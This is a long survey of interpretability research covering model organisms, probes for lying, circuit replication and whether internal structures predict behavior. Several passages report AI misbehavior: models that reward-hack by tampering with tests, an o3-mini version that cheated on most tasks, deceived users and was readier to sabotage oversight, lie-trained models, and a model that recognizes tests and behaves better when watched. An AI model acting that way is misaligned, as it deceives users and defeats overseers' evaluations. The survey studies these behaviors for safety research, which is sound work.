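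Training can also make an organism unrealistic by damaging it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose checking that an organism keeps its general abilities and still reasons and responds like the original model. They planted biases about patients' sex, age and race in a language model that answered medical questions. Preference training damaged the model's medical knowledge less than training it to copy the biased answers did. Mixing in ordinary chat data made its written reasoning less like the original's in all six comparisons, partly because the model picked up the style of the added text.

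They recommend preference training without chat data, followed by averaging the model organism's weights with the original model's. In one organism, averaging raised medical accuracy from 82% to 97% of the original model's level. The bias stayed about as strong with 80% of the weight on the trained version, but became too weak at 60% or less.

A trait isn't always harder to find in an organism that is more like the original model. Among 19 of the organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*, those with more general knowledge were easier to read with a tool that translates activations into words (correlation 0.76). In the medical organisms, whether the correlation was positive or negative depended on the bias. Wang, Bau and Wallace point out that these are only correlations, but the results suggest that a damaged organism can make a method look better or worse than it is.

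### Traits that nobody planted

The most convincing reply would be to let a trait arise by itself in a model and test the structural sign on that model. The obvious candidate is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that many earlier experiments used prompts or selected examples to teach models to hack, which may not resemble how hacking develops in real training.

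Getting broad misalignment this way has been difficult. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported broad misalignment in models that had learned to hack in the company's own training environments, but their method also used synthetic documents. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, followed up on this work but found misalignment rates too low to conclude much about one proposed remedy. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to hack from rewards alone and hardly misbehaved otherwise.

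The OpenAI researchers tested a version of o3-mini that had learned from rewards to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, although it deceived users more about tools it didn't have and was more willing to sabotage oversight. They found that the toxic persona feature was more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat from written examples. They didn't report a similar test on the o3-mini model, which had developed its cheating during training.

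*Breaking Bad* (2026) identifies activations associated with a task going badly, without using any examples of hacking. It reports from steering experiments that these activations make reward hacking more likely.

The closest comparison of planted and learned traits concerns lying. Probes trained on models instructed to be honest or deceptive can detect other instructed lies almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study in which the average AUC across four models fell to 0.376 on new subjects after reinforcement learning, which is worse than guessing. This could mean that probes for planted lies don't work on models that learn to lie because lying is rewarded.

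*The Truth Was Never Gone* gives a different explanation. If a probe is trained only on a model's truthful answers, the true answer is always the one the model is about to give, so the probe could be detecting either. These probes scored near zero on lies, as they would if they had learned to detect the upcoming answer. Probes trained on both truthful and deceptive answers scored 1.000 at the final layer, even on a model that reinforcement learning had taught to answer falsely every time.

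In other model families, an apparent difference between instructed and reward-trained lying also disappeared when the two kinds of model behaved alike. Here the sign failed because of the examples used to build the probe, and whether the lying was planted or learned seems to have mattered less. Researchers still had to choose the rewards that made these models lie, so they knew which answers were lies. Nobody would have those labels for a model that started lying unnoticed in ordinary training.

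## Can a structure predict a behavior it does not cause?

A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, and structures inside a model could be useful in the same way. A probe that reliably flags lies would be useful even if the model never used the activity that the probe detects. Researchers disagree about how far to trust such a predictor without knowing why it works.

### The case for prediction

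In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) argue that predicting what a model will do with new inputs is a good goal in itself. They want AI models to have something like engineering tolerances, the limits beyond which an instrument may fail. For that purpose, a structure only has to accompany the behavior reliably, even if it does not cause it. They connect this view to instrumentalism in the philosophy of science, which holds that theories should predict what we observe, whether or not the things they describe are real.

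They also point out that interventions can mislead. Editing genes with CRISPR can activate p53, a protein that suppresses tumors. Biologists then unintentionally select cells in which p53 works badly, which distorts cancer research. Ablating part of a neural network can also have side effects.

The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) treats prediction as a test of explanations. It argues that an explanation that identifies a real mechanism should also predict behavior on new inputs where the mechanism still applies but competing shortcuts no longer work. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) made prediction the training objective. One network compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a second uses that list to answer questions about the model.

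### Brackets that fit two rules

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets as valid or invalid. Either of two rules would label every training string correctly. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Every training string satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "(()))". To find out which rule a model had learned, the researchers tested it on strings like "())(", which satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule.

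The models had one to three layers and differed in their number of heads, their random seeds and their weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. All of them got at least 99% of familiar strings right, so nobody could have told them apart by those scores. On the unfamiliar strings, 66 models accepted everything, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%, as the nesting rule mostly requires. Another 18 judged strings by the first bracket alone, a shortcut that would have failed on half of the invalid familiar strings.

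Each model gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined where the heads attend from that marker. They call a position a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones by that point, as at the third bracket of "())(". They searched for heads whose attention separates violations from other positions on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both. Some of these heads always attend more to violations. A more common type, the sign-matching head, attends more to violations if the last bracket is itself a violation, and more to other positions if it isn't.

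Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested strings. Such a head was present in 68% of all the models that did so. The 96% is less impressive because two-layer models tended towards nesting anyway.

The researchers also tested predictions on models they had held out. The table gives the AUC for predicting which models follow the nesting rule.

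| What the prediction uses | New models, familiar training settings | New models, new training settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Whether the model has such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Someone who had seen other models trained with the same settings could predict a model's behavior better from those models than from its attention heads. The heads help when the settings are new, but general statistics, such as the largest attention weight, did slightly better and require no theory of nesting. So the prediction works, but it doesn't depend on interpreting the heads correctly.

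The second experiment used 79 language models that turn statements into questions. In the familiar sentences, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the first auxiliary verb ("does") is also the main one, so a model could learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main one to the front. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", because only moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

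Li and colleagues looked for attention heads in the first three layers that give the main auxiliary over 20% of their attention on most familiar sentences. They found at least one in 59 of the 79 models, and 76% of those 59 mostly moved the main auxiliary in unfamiliar sentences. Of all the models that did so, 85% had such a head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models behaved this way, so guessing it for every model would have been right 67% of the time. Such a head is therefore only modest evidence that a model will mostly move the main auxiliary.

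### Heads that work against the rule they predict

To test whether attention patterns cause the nesting rule, Li and colleagues applied uniform attention ablation to every head in the bracket models. Models with violation-detecting heads got worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected if those heads help, but models with sign-matching heads got better. The sign-matching pattern had been suppressing the nesting rule, even though models with this pattern were more likely to follow the rule. They found the same thing when they ablated one head at a time or used mean ablation.

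They suggest that sign-matching heads could be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or that the heads malfunction on unfamiliar strings. If they are a side effect, whatever leads a model to learn nesting also produces the heads, so the heads can indicate that a model has learned the rule without helping it apply the rule.

The suppression shows up when Li and colleagues classify heads by what they do on unfamiliar strings, but the forecasts above used heads classified on familiar ones. A quarter of the sign-matching heads switch to favoring violations on unfamiliar strings. When the researchers ablated heads classified on familiar strings, models tended to get worse at nesting, whichever type of head they had. Heads classified on unfamiliar strings also predict the nesting rule, so a structure can predict a rule that it suppresses. But someone with only familiar strings couldn't have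 identified the suppressing heads in advance.

In the question models, ablating the heads that predict the rule changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average. These heads seem neither to support nor to suppress the rule. Li and colleagues therefore describe the reversal in the bracket models only as proof that such cases exist.

### Ablation depends on the inputs too

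Making attention uniform lowered the bracket models' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often had a large effect on their answers to unfamiliar ones. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24, perhaps partly because the effects on familiar strings were too small to vary much between models. Li and colleagues suspect that backup components compensate for the missing attention on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. A component may therefore matter on new inputs even if ablating it has no effect on familiar ones.

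The choice of ablation can also change how input-specific a circuit seems. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares how circuits perform on the group of inputs used to find them and on other groups. With resample ablation, circuits did slightly better on their own group in every model. With mean ablation, this advantage was not statistically significant in any model, and with zero ablation it vanished.

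Li and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from simple tasks with known rules, and from hundreds of models they could train and compare. Larger models probably vary less between training runs and depend less on single heads. A structure that predicts behavior is also harder to find when nobody knows what rules a model might be following.

### Do causal features predict better?

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether features that a model uses to produce its answers are better at predicting its mistakes. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, including the one with Mary and John. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

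1. Take an algorithm for the task and find the part of the activations that carries its key variable, such as the position of the repeated name.
2. Copy the value of that variable from a new prompt into several familiar prompts that the model answered correctly.
3. Check whether the answers change as the algorithm predicts. The more often they do, the more likely it is that the model also answered the new prompt correctly.

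The idea is that a model that handles the new prompt in its usual way will compute a usable value for the variable. If it doesn't, a correct answer would be partly luck.

The researchers then made ten changes to details that shouldn't affect the answer. The table gives the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones after four of these changes.

| Task and change | Model's confidence (best version) | Probe at the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
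| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is a price within a range? New currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Mary and John, with names in another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, with new examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice questions, with distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

Counterfactual simulation did best after eight of the ten changes and raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. On the price task, the probe at the end of the prompt and a probe on the causal variable itself both scored 0.955 before the currency sign changed. Both scores fell after the change, with the probe on the causal variable dropping to 0.693. So knowing where the model keeps the variable helped only a little on this task, while testing whether the variable still worked helped much more.

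A causal feature can still be a poor predictor. Huang and colleagues found features in early layers that strongly affect the answer but hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones, probably because the model computes them correctly either way. Causal methods also had no advantage on ordinary multiple-choice questions, which cover subjects from algebra to law and share little except their format. Researchers also need an algorithm to apply the method, and they don't have one for most of what language models do.

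These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because the two groups predict different things. A by-product of training can help identify which models learned a rule. But a trained model has that by-product whatever the input, so its presence can't show which of the model's answers will be wrong.

The advantage of causal features is less consistent when models judge code. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, adapted the same methods to models that judge whether a program is correct. They trained predictors of whether a model's judgment was right, using programs in one language, and tested them on programs in another. A probe on the causal part of the activations beat the best non-causal method by 0.04 AUC on average for Qwen3-Coder-30B, but no method was clearly best for gpt-oss-20b. When the new programs came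 from a different benchmark, none of the methods for predicting the models' judgments was reliable.

A feature that plays a causal role in one setting also may not carry over to another. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied how four models represent relations such as "opposite of". They ranked attention heads by their causal effect on the answer, and separately by how consistently the heads represent a relation across English prompts, foreign-language prompts and multiple-choice questions. The top 20 heads on the two lists had at most four in common.

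They then used each set of heads to steer Llama 3.1 70B towards the opposite of "salty". With vectors from ordinary English prompts, the causal heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points and the consistent heads by 49. With vectors from multiple-choice prompts, the causal heads mainly made the model produce an opening bracket, while the consistent heads still raised "sweet" by 35 points. Across the study, the consistent heads had smaller effects but kept more of their effect when the prompt format changed.

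### Knowing when a method will stop working

Joshi and colleagues accept that a method can be useful before anyone understands it. They mention concepts from a chess program that improved the play of grandmasters, and steering vectors that make models refuse requests. But they object that success on one set of inputs doesn't show when the method will fail. Edits to a model's knowledge can stop working when someone rewords the question, and probes can fail on new kinds of text. That may be acceptable in exploratory research, but they think developers of safety-critical systems have to ask why a method works and when it will stop working.

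They explain the problem in terms of identifiability, meaning whether the evidence rules out the alternative answers. Two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, look and weigh the same, and only a test with a magnet can tell them apart. Similarly, familiar strings can't show which rule a bracket model has learned. A structural feature such as a sign-matching head can indicate the rule only if the link between head and rule holds for the next model. If researchers know what produces the link, they can check whether it's still there.

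Li and colleagues could reply that causal evidence has the same weakness, since their ablations had different effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings. That is a good reply to anyone who treats a single ablation as proof of a general mechanism. It works less well against Joshi and colleagues, who don't expect an intervention on one set of prompts to show what happens on another. They want researchers to state the assumptions under which a result should carry over, so that others can test them.

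### Judging methods by their results

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind take a third position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but now judges its work by proxy tasks. A proxy task is a smaller problem that gives measurable feedback, and success on it should make researchers more confident that they are approaching their real goal.

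Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to show no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's usual tests, but it had also become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The researchers didn't need a full account of how the model recognizes tests to learn that its original score was misleading.

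The team also changed its mind about its own methods after using proxy tasks. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations. It had expected probes built on autoencoder features to hold up better on new kinds of input because people could interpret those features. The proxy tasks showed that this was mostly false, which better reconstruction scores would not have revealed.

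This position overlaps with that of Li and colleagues, because Nanda and colleagues count a falsifiable prediction about a model as a proxy task. But Nanda and colleagues would probably want more than the bracket experiments, because they hold work on toy models and model organisms to a higher standard. Researchers can easily end up studying quirks of these models that real systems don't share.

They also warn about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people optimize for it. A lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic reply, treats this as a risk for the whole approach.

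Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also solve the proxy but fail at the real goal. They think the failure of the autoencoder probes shows why identifiability matters, because the training data hadn't determined which features should carry over. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao compares using methods that nobody understands to fixing software by changing settings until it works, and he expects such fixes to break as AI systems change. Understanding why a method works should at least give researchers some warning of such failures.

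That warning isn't available yet for large models. Gao himself says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding researchers have devised. A commenter on his post adds that nobody could be certain of an explanation without ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model, and that self-repair makes this hard in practice. So for now, the choice is mostly between methods people partly understand and methods they barely understand.

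### Different uses need different evidence

Suppose a company has trained fifty bracket models and wants one that follows the nesting rule. It can pick a model with a sign-matching head, whether or not the head helps the model follow the rule. But if the company tried to improve the model by strengthening that head, it could easily make the model worse. To redesign or control a model, people need to know what its parts do.

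Monitoring is more like picking a model, because a probe used as a monitor only has to predict well on the inputs it will be used on. Campos and colleagues note that developers already use probes as first checks that take little compute, to decide what needs a check that takes more. Geometric predictors of steerability may similarly help someone choose a model to steer, even if changing the geometry wouldn't make a model easier to steer.

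A sign that only predicts a behavior can still fail when developers train models differently. In the bracket experiments, the heads predicted less well on models with a new combination of depth and weight decay, and models from two different companies differ far more than that.

Rewarding or penalizing models for the sign during training is a greater danger. Suppose 60 of 100 models follow the nesting rule, and the telltale head appears in 40 of those and 2 of the others. Then 40 of the 42 models with the head (95%) follow the rule. If the company rewards models for having the head, all 100 may develop it without any change in the rule they follow. Only 60% of the models with the head would then follow the rule, so the head would no longer help predict which models do. Similarly, penalizing a model whenever a probe detects a lie could teach it to lie without setting off the probe.

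This can also happen with causal structures. In the experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, training a model while pushing its activations away from a persona direction seems to have made misalignment more common. A model under such pressure may develop another route to the same behavior. Knowing the cause helps researchers look for such routes but doesn't guarantee they will find them.

### Evidence that would favor each side

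A success outside toy tasks would most strengthen the predictive view. Researchers could examine the structure of language models from several developers, publish forecasts of how each will behave on a new kind of input, and then run the test. The forecasts should be more accurate than ones based only on the models' training settings and ordinary test scores. Evidence that the same structural signs still predict behavior in models trained in new ways would also help.

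The most relevant evidence for the causal view would be correct predictions of failure. If understanding a mechanism shows when a method will stop working, researchers should be able to name the inputs that will break it before trying them. Wang and colleagues did this on a small scale when they used their circuit to design sentences that GPT-2 small would get wrong. Similar successes on large models would be much stronger evidence than another high score on familiar prompts. If causal predictors did no better than ordinary probes on most models, as happened with gpt-oss-20b, the case for using them in monitoring would weaken, though redesigning a model would still require knowledge of causes.

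The pragmatic view depends on whether the methods that do best on proxy tasks are the right ones. Researchers could test this by ranking several methods on today's proxy tasks and checking whether the ranking holds for later models and harder problems. If the best-ranked methods kept changing, success on a proxy task would be a poor reason to rely on a method.

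## How often such claims have held up

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have tracked whether a representative sample of structural claims held up. The Open Science Collaboration did something similar for psychology in 2015, when it repeated 100 published studies and got a statistically significant result in about 36% of them, compared with 97% of the originals. For structural claims about AI models, there are only surveys of how researchers word them, checks of whether the code runs, and retests of a few well-known results.

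In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to measuring how often such claims hold up. They picked 16 recent interpretability papers, gave AI agents only the main claim of each, and had the agents design and run their own experiments. Human experts and language models then scored the work. But an agent could still score well if its results contradicted the paper and it gave a plausible reason for the difference. The scores therefore measure the quality of the agents' work rather than how many of the 16 claims were right.

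### How strongly researchers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and rated each on Pearl's three levels twice, once for its method and once for its wording. They counted probing as association, patching as intervention, and phrases such as "encodes" or "the circuit" as claims at the highest level. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% were worded at a higher level than their method (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%). For 12.4%, the wording was two levels higher, typically because a paper used a probe and then wrote that the model "encodes" something.

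The rate was about the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers (53.3% against 52.9%), so lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording. Papers that looked for circuits had the highest average rate, at 64%, and applied papers had the lowest, at 35%.

These figures depend heavily on the coding rules. A paper that wrote "may encode" got the same code as one that wrote "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims that were too strong only because of a conventional verb or the word "the", the rate fell from 53.5% to 47.0%. They are also inconsistent about "encodes", the most important verb. Their coding rules put it at the highest level, but the checklist they offer to other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, so by that standard a probing paper doesn't overstate its findings by using the word.

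Language models did most of the classifying. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main set of classifications, and seven models, including Opus again, then classified the same claims independently. Their agreement about wording was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which fell short of the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The share of claims rated as overstated ranged from 34% to 66% across the models. Opus itself found only 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt.

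The survey also measures wording rather than truth. One of its worked examples is a very strongly worded paper whose findings several groups have replicated. Joshi and colleagues searched citations, code repositories and forum posts for signs that each claim had been replicated or failed to replicate. But they report no results from this search, and the part of their analysis script that would tabulate them is switched off. They have published de-identified annotations, so someone else may be able to count the outcomes, though the count could cover only claims that somebody had tried to replicate.

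Lin and Liu checked whether ten papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. None had a section on assumptions, though six discussed some of their assumptions. Eight relied at least partly on a good score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behavior, without explaining why that score supports a causal claim. The other two papers were about how such scores can mislead.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, and one person coded them. They then had two people code 30 papers and again found no sections on assumptions. But those coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which wouldn't show whether a paper had such a section.

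### Whether the code runs

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI system that checks interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the report. They tried it on 30 projects. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence problem, such as a conclusion that didn't follow from the evidence.

AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects, so these aren't failure rates for published papers. The standard was also strict, because a project failed a checklist item if it failed in any of the system's three runs. Many failures were minor, such as a missing software package. One project by human researchers had a notebook file that wouldn't open, and another lacked the code for two analyses in its paper, but neither problem shows that a finding was wrong.

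Some of the agents' projects had more serious problems. One report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit, although the circuit scored −4.2% of the full model's score. Human experts who used the same checklist found 87 failures across the 30 projects. The AI system caught 67 of those and reported 51 others.

Results are hard to reproduce across machine learning. *RECLAIM* (2026) cites a 2019 effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the original code. It also reports that the strongest AI agent it tested reproduced 41% of papers when the code, data and weights were available, and 12% when there was no code. Some of those failures were probably due to the agent's limitations rather than flaws in the papers.

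### Retests of published circuits

The circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between "Mary" and "John" is probably the most thoroughly studied circuit in a language model. Its discoverers used mean ablation to measure its faithfulness, which they scored at 87%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reexamined this circuit and two others, one for Python documentation and one for facts about athletes. It found that small, reasonable changes to the ablation method often changed the scores a lot.

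Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, a web page that grades 13 well-known claims, puts the Mary and John circuit below 50% under other kinds of ablation. The discoverers may still have picked the right heads, since some ablations also insert misleading information that the circuit has to overcome. The claim that this circuit accounts for 87% of the model's performance therefore depends on both the heads and the ablation method.

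*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) replaces the single score with three statistical tests:

1. Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other.
2. Independence: if you remove the circuit, the performance of what's left should tell you nothing about how well the full model does.
3. Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should noticeably change its performance.

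The researchers applied these tests to six circuits. The circuits written into a model by hand behaved as an ideal circuit should, but those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria only to varying degrees. The tests can therefore recognize a real circuit, and the discovered ones seem to be approximations.

Mechanistic Validity grades 13 claims, with similar results. Two are "validated", but both concern toy models. One, about induction heads, is "triangulated", meaning methods with different weaknesses agree on it. Seven are "causally suggestive", because interventions show that the structure matters but leave important gaps. The other three are only "proposed".

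The 13 cases are hand-picked, and the grades aren't firm. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, a companion page, uses a circuit for comparing years as an example of a higher grade than the case studies give it. It also describes the Python circuit as undecided, because the model might track which variable name belongs to which argument or just copy from a fixed position. Researchers could test this with prompts for which the two explanations predict different answers, but according to *Verdicts* nobody has.

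### Features that change with the random seed

Researchers who say that a model has a feature for some concept have often found it with a sparse autoencoder, but an autoencoder trained with a different random seed can find different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the activations of an MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. With about 131,000 features in each autoencoder, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds.

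The same problem appeared in several layers of three language models. It was worse for a popular type of autoencoder that keeps only a fixed number of the most active features, even when the autoencoders compared were equally sparse. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that autoencoders can function alike without finding the same features.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to break down a model's activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. That weakens claims about which features a model "has", but not every claim about a single feature. If strengthening a coffee feature makes a model write about coffee, that result holds even if an autoencoder trained with a different random seed wouldn't have produced the feature. To support a stronger claim, a researcher could train several autoencoders with different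 seeds and report whether the feature appears in all of them.

### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given a line of verse that ended with "grab it", the model ended the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the ending only when the researchers did it at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a different word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

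Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the same thing in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The features came from cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but use sparse features to predict the outputs of several MLPs. In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme that Jacopin tested, steering worked at a single position, as it had in Claude. But that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word, and steering at the line break had no effect.

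An intervention just before the rhyme can change the next word even if the model never planned it. Random features also had their largest effects there, though these were much smaller. Only two of the seven combinations had effects large enough to change what the model wrote. Jacopin had earlier described a similar experiment as a replication of Anthropic's result. The two graphs look alike, with one spike and no effect elsewhere, but Jacopin's spike is in the wrong place to be evidence of planning.

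These prompts stopped just before the rhyme, so there may have been nothing left to plan. Jacopin therefore cut them off at the line break and let the models write the whole last line. In one setup with Gemma 2 2B, 703 of 720 lines began with the added word when the model was steered at the line break, and none did without steering. Steering barely affected the rhyme, with 38 lines ending in the new rhyme compared with 21 without steering. Excluding lines that ended in the added word itself removed most of this difference, leaving 23 with steering and 17 without.

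Jacopin's last test used no features, in case the transcoders had missed the plan. It used pairs of poems identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. Jacopin copied all of Gemma's activations at the line break, at every layer, from one poem to the other. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the copying, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The activations at the line break did differ between the two poems, so the model carried some information there about how the third line ended, but it doesn't seem to have used it to choose the rhyme.

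Jacopin describes planning as "not recovered" in these models rather than refuted, which seems right. Claude 3.5 Haiku is much larger, and Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found stronger signs of rhyme planning in larger Qwen3 models. The test without features also covered only Gemma. For now, the claim about Claude stands, but there is good evidence against extending it to small models.

### Induction heads and learning from examples

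In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use what came earlier in its prompt. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

Much of the evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" was about timing. Early in training, models with at least two layers suddenly became better at using context, and induction heads formed at the same time. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, did not show this jump. Something else could have caused both changes, so the researchers altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. One-layer models then showed the jump too, and larger models showed it earlier. The researchers also ablated induction heads in small models and found that in-context learning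 got worse. But for large models they had only correlations, and they called their case preliminary and indirect.

Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt (2025) compared the roles of induction heads and function vector heads in how 12 language models learn a task from a few examples. Function vector heads produce a summary of the task, such as "give the opposite". Some heads are of both kinds, so ablating all the induction heads also removes some function vector heads. After accounting for this overlap, Yin and Steinhardt found that the learning depended mainly on function vector heads, especially in larger models.

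They also found that many function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training. Induction heads may therefore help a model develop the ability to learn from examples, even if the finished model relies more on other heads. The selective neurons in image classifiers seemed to follow a similar pattern.

The two studies measured different abilities. Ordinary text repeats names and phrases, so copying helps a model predict the 500th token, but it's less useful for learning what "opposite" means from three examples. Yin and Steinhardt's results are therefore evidence against induction heads being responsible for in-context learning in general, but induction heads may still play a large role in predicting long texts.

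The more modest claim, that induction heads continue repeated patterns, has held up well. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that these heads appear in models of various sizes, at similar depths and at similar points in training. Trott also studied heads that attend to the previous token, which induction heads depend on, in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. In all four sizes, the previous-token heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, but their location varied more. Findings about when a head forms may therefore carry over to other models better than findings about where it is. Trott looked only at where the heads attend and didn't ablate them, so the study doesn't show how they affect the model's output.

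### Three explanations of the same small networks

An explanation that fits the evidence can turn out to be wrong or incomplete, even in networks small enough for researchers to study every weight. One example is networks that learn to combine the elements of a group, which in mathematics is a set of operations that you can combine and undo. For example, the 120 ways to rearrange five cards form a group. The network receives two rearrangements and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

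In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed that such networks multiply matrices. You can represent each rearrangement g by a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. The network would then score each possible answer c by

score(c) = trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For the right answer, ρ(c)⁻¹ undoes the other two matrices, leaving the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. Chughtai and colleagues found patterns in the weights and outputs that fit this explanation.

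Dashiell Stander and colleagues came to a different conclusion after studying networks trained to combine rearrangements of five or six items. They found neurons that sort the rearrangements into classes called cosets. One class contains every rearrangement that moves the fourth item to second place. If the first rearrangement does this and the next moves the item in second place to fifth, together they move the fourth item to fifth place, which rules out all but 24 of the 120 possible answers for five items. A few more facts of this kind are enough to find the answer without multiplying any matrices.

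Some of the evidence fit both explanations. A neuron that responds only to the class of a rearrangement also produces a pattern you can write in terms of the matrices, so finding that pattern doesn't show that the network multiplies them.

In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues found further structure in these networks and used it to connect the two explanations. They gave their explanation an unusually strict test by turning it into a proof that a network must reach at least a certain accuracy. For networks trained on five items, the proof took less computation than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. For the other 55%, either their explanation left something out or the proof was too loose.

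*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes a dispute in which a third study found two earlier papers both partly right but hard to compare because their methods differed. The paper proposes a system for reviewing interpretability research continuously, so that such conflicts come to light sooner. The networks in this dispute were tiny and everyone knew the correct answers, but neither is true when researchers try to explain how a large language model comes to refuse a request.

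### Why well-known cases are a biased sample

Of the 37 structural claims in the table below, 6 held, 14 were narrowed, 4 were replaced by another explanation, 8 failed and 5 are untested. A "narrowed" claim held only for some models, inputs or measures, or explained only part of the behavior. A claim is "untested" if nobody has changed that structure on its own to see whether the behavior changes.

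These numbers aren't a success rate for all such claims, because researchers often retest the ones they doubt. Suppose 70 out of 100 claims are true, and critics retest only the ten that look weakest. If three of those hold up, the success rate among published retests is 30% instead of 70%. A surprising failure is also easier to publish and more useful as an example than a routine success.

Other biases make claims look more reliable than they are. Researchers drop many ideas after a failed first experiment and never write about them. They also tend to study tasks with clear right answers, in small models where they can run many experiments. A structure that explains how GPT-2 small picks a name may be much easier to find than one that explains deception in a current model. Weak claims can also go unrefuted because nobody has retested them.

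| Structure | Claimed behavior | Test | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Format direction in Gemma 2 2B | Wrapping JSON in code-block markers | Added it | Held |
| Direction separating invented names from real ones | Making up answers | Added it | Failed: more made-up answers |
| Refusal direction | Refusing harmful requests | Added and removed it | Held, though it may not be the only route |
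| Wealth-seeking direction in one head of Qwen 2.5 14B | Wealth-seeking answers | Added it | Failed: the trait became weaker |
| Phrase boundaries in BERT | Predicting words | Erased them | Failed |
| Attention weights | Determining predictions | Changed them, or moved them to a simpler network | Narrowed |
| Choice among experts in Switch Heads | Better text prediction | Cut the experts to one | Narrowed: the gate helped by itself |
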